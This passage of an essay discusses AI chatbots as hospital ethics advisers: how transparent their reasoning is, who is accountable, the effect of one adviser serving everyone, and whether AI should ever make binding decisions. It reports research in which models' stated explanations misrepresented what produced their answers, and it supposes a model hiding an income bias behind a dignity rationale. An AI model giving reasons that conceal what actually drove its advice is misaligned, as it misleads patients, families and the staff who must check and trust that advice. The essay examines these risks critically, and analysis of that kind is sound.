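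A program might have produced the same conclusion, with the explanation that autonomy outweighed beneficence. Byrnes and Robinson compare this to saying that a football team won because it scored more points. The nurses would know the program's conclusion but couldn't justify it to anyone.

Chatbots write out their reasons. Byrnes and Robinson consider using a chatbot to explain another program's recommendation. They compare this to an obstetrician who recommends a cesarean section because he wants to play golf, then searches online for a medical reason. The reason he finds might be good, but it isn't why he recommended the surgery.

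The comparison is less exact for a chatbot that gives both the advice and the reasons, but its stated reasons may still not be what produced the answer. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) cite earlier experiments in which models' step-by-step explanations misrepresented what had led to their answers. They also gave 13 models six classic dilemmas and had another model sort the replies into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning. The top two stages, which appeal to abstract principles, accounted for 86% of the replies, compared with about 20% for people. Most models' choices fit their reasons fairly well, but a few models cited abstract principles and then made choices that the researchers associated with lower stages.

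That mismatch is weak evidence of insincere reasons. Kohlberg classified people by how they argued rather than what they chose, because someone at any stage can argue for either side of a dilemma. The earlier experiments are more troubling because they tested what actually influenced the answer.

Hospital staff need an adviser's reasons both to justify a decision and to judge whether to trust the adviser. A chatbot's reasons can justify a decision whatever produced them. If a chatbot had pointed out the difference between one forced dose and two a day indefinitely, the nurses could have checked the argument and repeated it to the family. But if a model recommends stopping treatment because the patient is poor and gives dignity as the reason, its explanation will hide the bias. Human consultants can hide their motives too, but examiners can test a model by changing the patient's income, running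 it again and seeing whether the advice changes.

The transparency objection is decisive against a program that gives only a score, but for a chatbot that explains its advice, it is a good reason to test the advice as well as read the explanation.

### Someone who answers for the advice

A hospital can hold an ethics consultant accountable for her advice by questioning, retraining or dismissing her. This safeguard works for AI only if a person takes responsibility for the model's advice. Byrnes and Robinson's candidates include the clinician who followed the advice, the developers and the administrators who bought the system. They argue that responsibility depends partly on authority. If a hospital expects its nurses to follow an AI system's advice, it can't fairly blame a nurse for following it.

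In a hospital, one trained person should decide whether to use the AI's advice, sign the note and meet the family. She needs the time and authority to reject the advice, because otherwise she is only there to take the blame. Liao and Blumenthal-Barby also want contracts with AI vendors to guarantee audit rights, require incident reports and settle who is liable. They want clinicians to be able to report an AI system's failures without being punished.

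These measures wouldn't help Mrs. Hale's son if he asked a chatbot at home. A developer could at least name an office to review complaints about moral advice, and publish the errors that office finds.

### One adviser for everyone

Ethics committees bring together people with different backgrounds, and different hospitals have different consultants. This variety is a safeguard that would also be lost if everyone used the same AI model.

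An adviser's personal leaning has a larger total effect when the same adviser serves more families, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 families face a choice between two acceptable options, and an adviser's leaning typically raises or lowers the share who stop treatment by 10 percentage points. If 100 consultants see ten families each and their leanings are unrelated, most of the effects cancel out. The typical shift in the total is 10 ÷ √100, or 1 percentage point, which is ten families. If one model advises all 1,000, its leaning shifts every group of families in the same direction, so the typical shift stays at 10 points, or 100 families.

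If an AI gives every hospital advice with the same leaning, it harms the population as a whole and makes the problem harder to notice. A particular family is no worse off, since it could just as easily have met a consultant with that leaning. But staff learn that a question is open when two consultants disagree about it, and if every hospital gets the same answer, they may think it is settled knowledge. Byrnes and Robinson fear that once staff treat a program's advice as authoritative, they will stop recognizing its mistakes and the mistakes will become entrenched.

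Besides treating similar families alike, uniform advice has the advantage that a developer that discovers a bias can correct it everywhere at once, whereas a hundred consultants would each have to change. Consultants' leanings aren't fully independent either, because they learn from many of the same books and colleagues.

Hospitals could restore some variety by asking several models. Genovese and colleagues describe research in which a panel of different models agreed with human judges more closely than a single large model did. That research mostly concerned factual questions, where a majority vote makes sense. On a moral question, the panel should show the family where the models disagree and why. Kasat and colleagues found that all 13 models argued in nearly the same high-minded style, so without such a comparison users may miss differences in priorities like those in the ValuePrism test.

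### Whether an AI should ever decide

Some committees can do more than advise, and a hospital or legislature might one day consider giving an AI system the same power. Byrnes and Robinson's second objection is that an AI system would cause problems whether or not staff had to follow its recommendations. If staff are free to ignore a recommendation, they will follow it only when they already agree, so they gain nothing by asking. If they have to follow it, nobody can stop a mistake caused by a gap in the training data or a typing error. A hospital could pay an ethicist to check each recommendation, but then it wouldn't save money and would hardly need the AI.

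The argument against optional advice is too strong, because people often change their minds after hearing a good reason. Byrnes and Robinson accept this for human ethicists, who can answer objections and learn more about the case as they talk. Current chatbots can do some of this, although they depend on what the user tells them. The argument against binding advice applies however well the system converses, since even a good system will sometimes be wrong.

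The best case for an AI adjudicator starts from the faults of the committees it would replace. Most of the people who voted to end Tinslee Lewis's life support worked for the hospital. An AI system wouldn't have colleagues to please. It could review a case the same day, apply the same standard in every hospital and publish its reasons. Examiners could test it beforehand for bias against poor or disabled patients. It might be most useful for a patient with no relatives or friends, if a physician would otherwise decide alone.

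A ruling from an AI model may be more consistent without being better. When experts disagree about whether a month of life is worth a month of pain, whoever chooses the model also influences the verdict. That would give a private company a share in a power that the Texas appeals court said belonged to the state. A hospital could also try several descriptions of the patient on the same model before the hearing and submit the one that got the ruling it wanted, which it can't do with a human committee. A mother who lost her case would be unable to confront anyone who had listened to her and accepted responsibility for the decision.

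These objections are decisive, at least for now, when the ruling would end life support against the wishes of the patient or family. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of Haas's coauthors works, gives organ allocation as another decision that shouldn't be left to AI without proof of moral competence. Such proof would address the worry about errors, but it wouldn't give the system a right to rule on people who never agreed to it.

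A more limited power is easier to defend. An AI system could check whether a committee had notified every relative and waited the required number of days, and send the case back if it hadn't. People could quickly correct a mistaken delay, though a patient in pain would suffer in the meantime.

Mrs. Hale's children might also agree to let a chatbot break their deadlock. Nobody would force a ruling on them, and either could still back out. But as surrogates they have to choose what their mother would have wanted, and the chatbot's only information about her would come from them.
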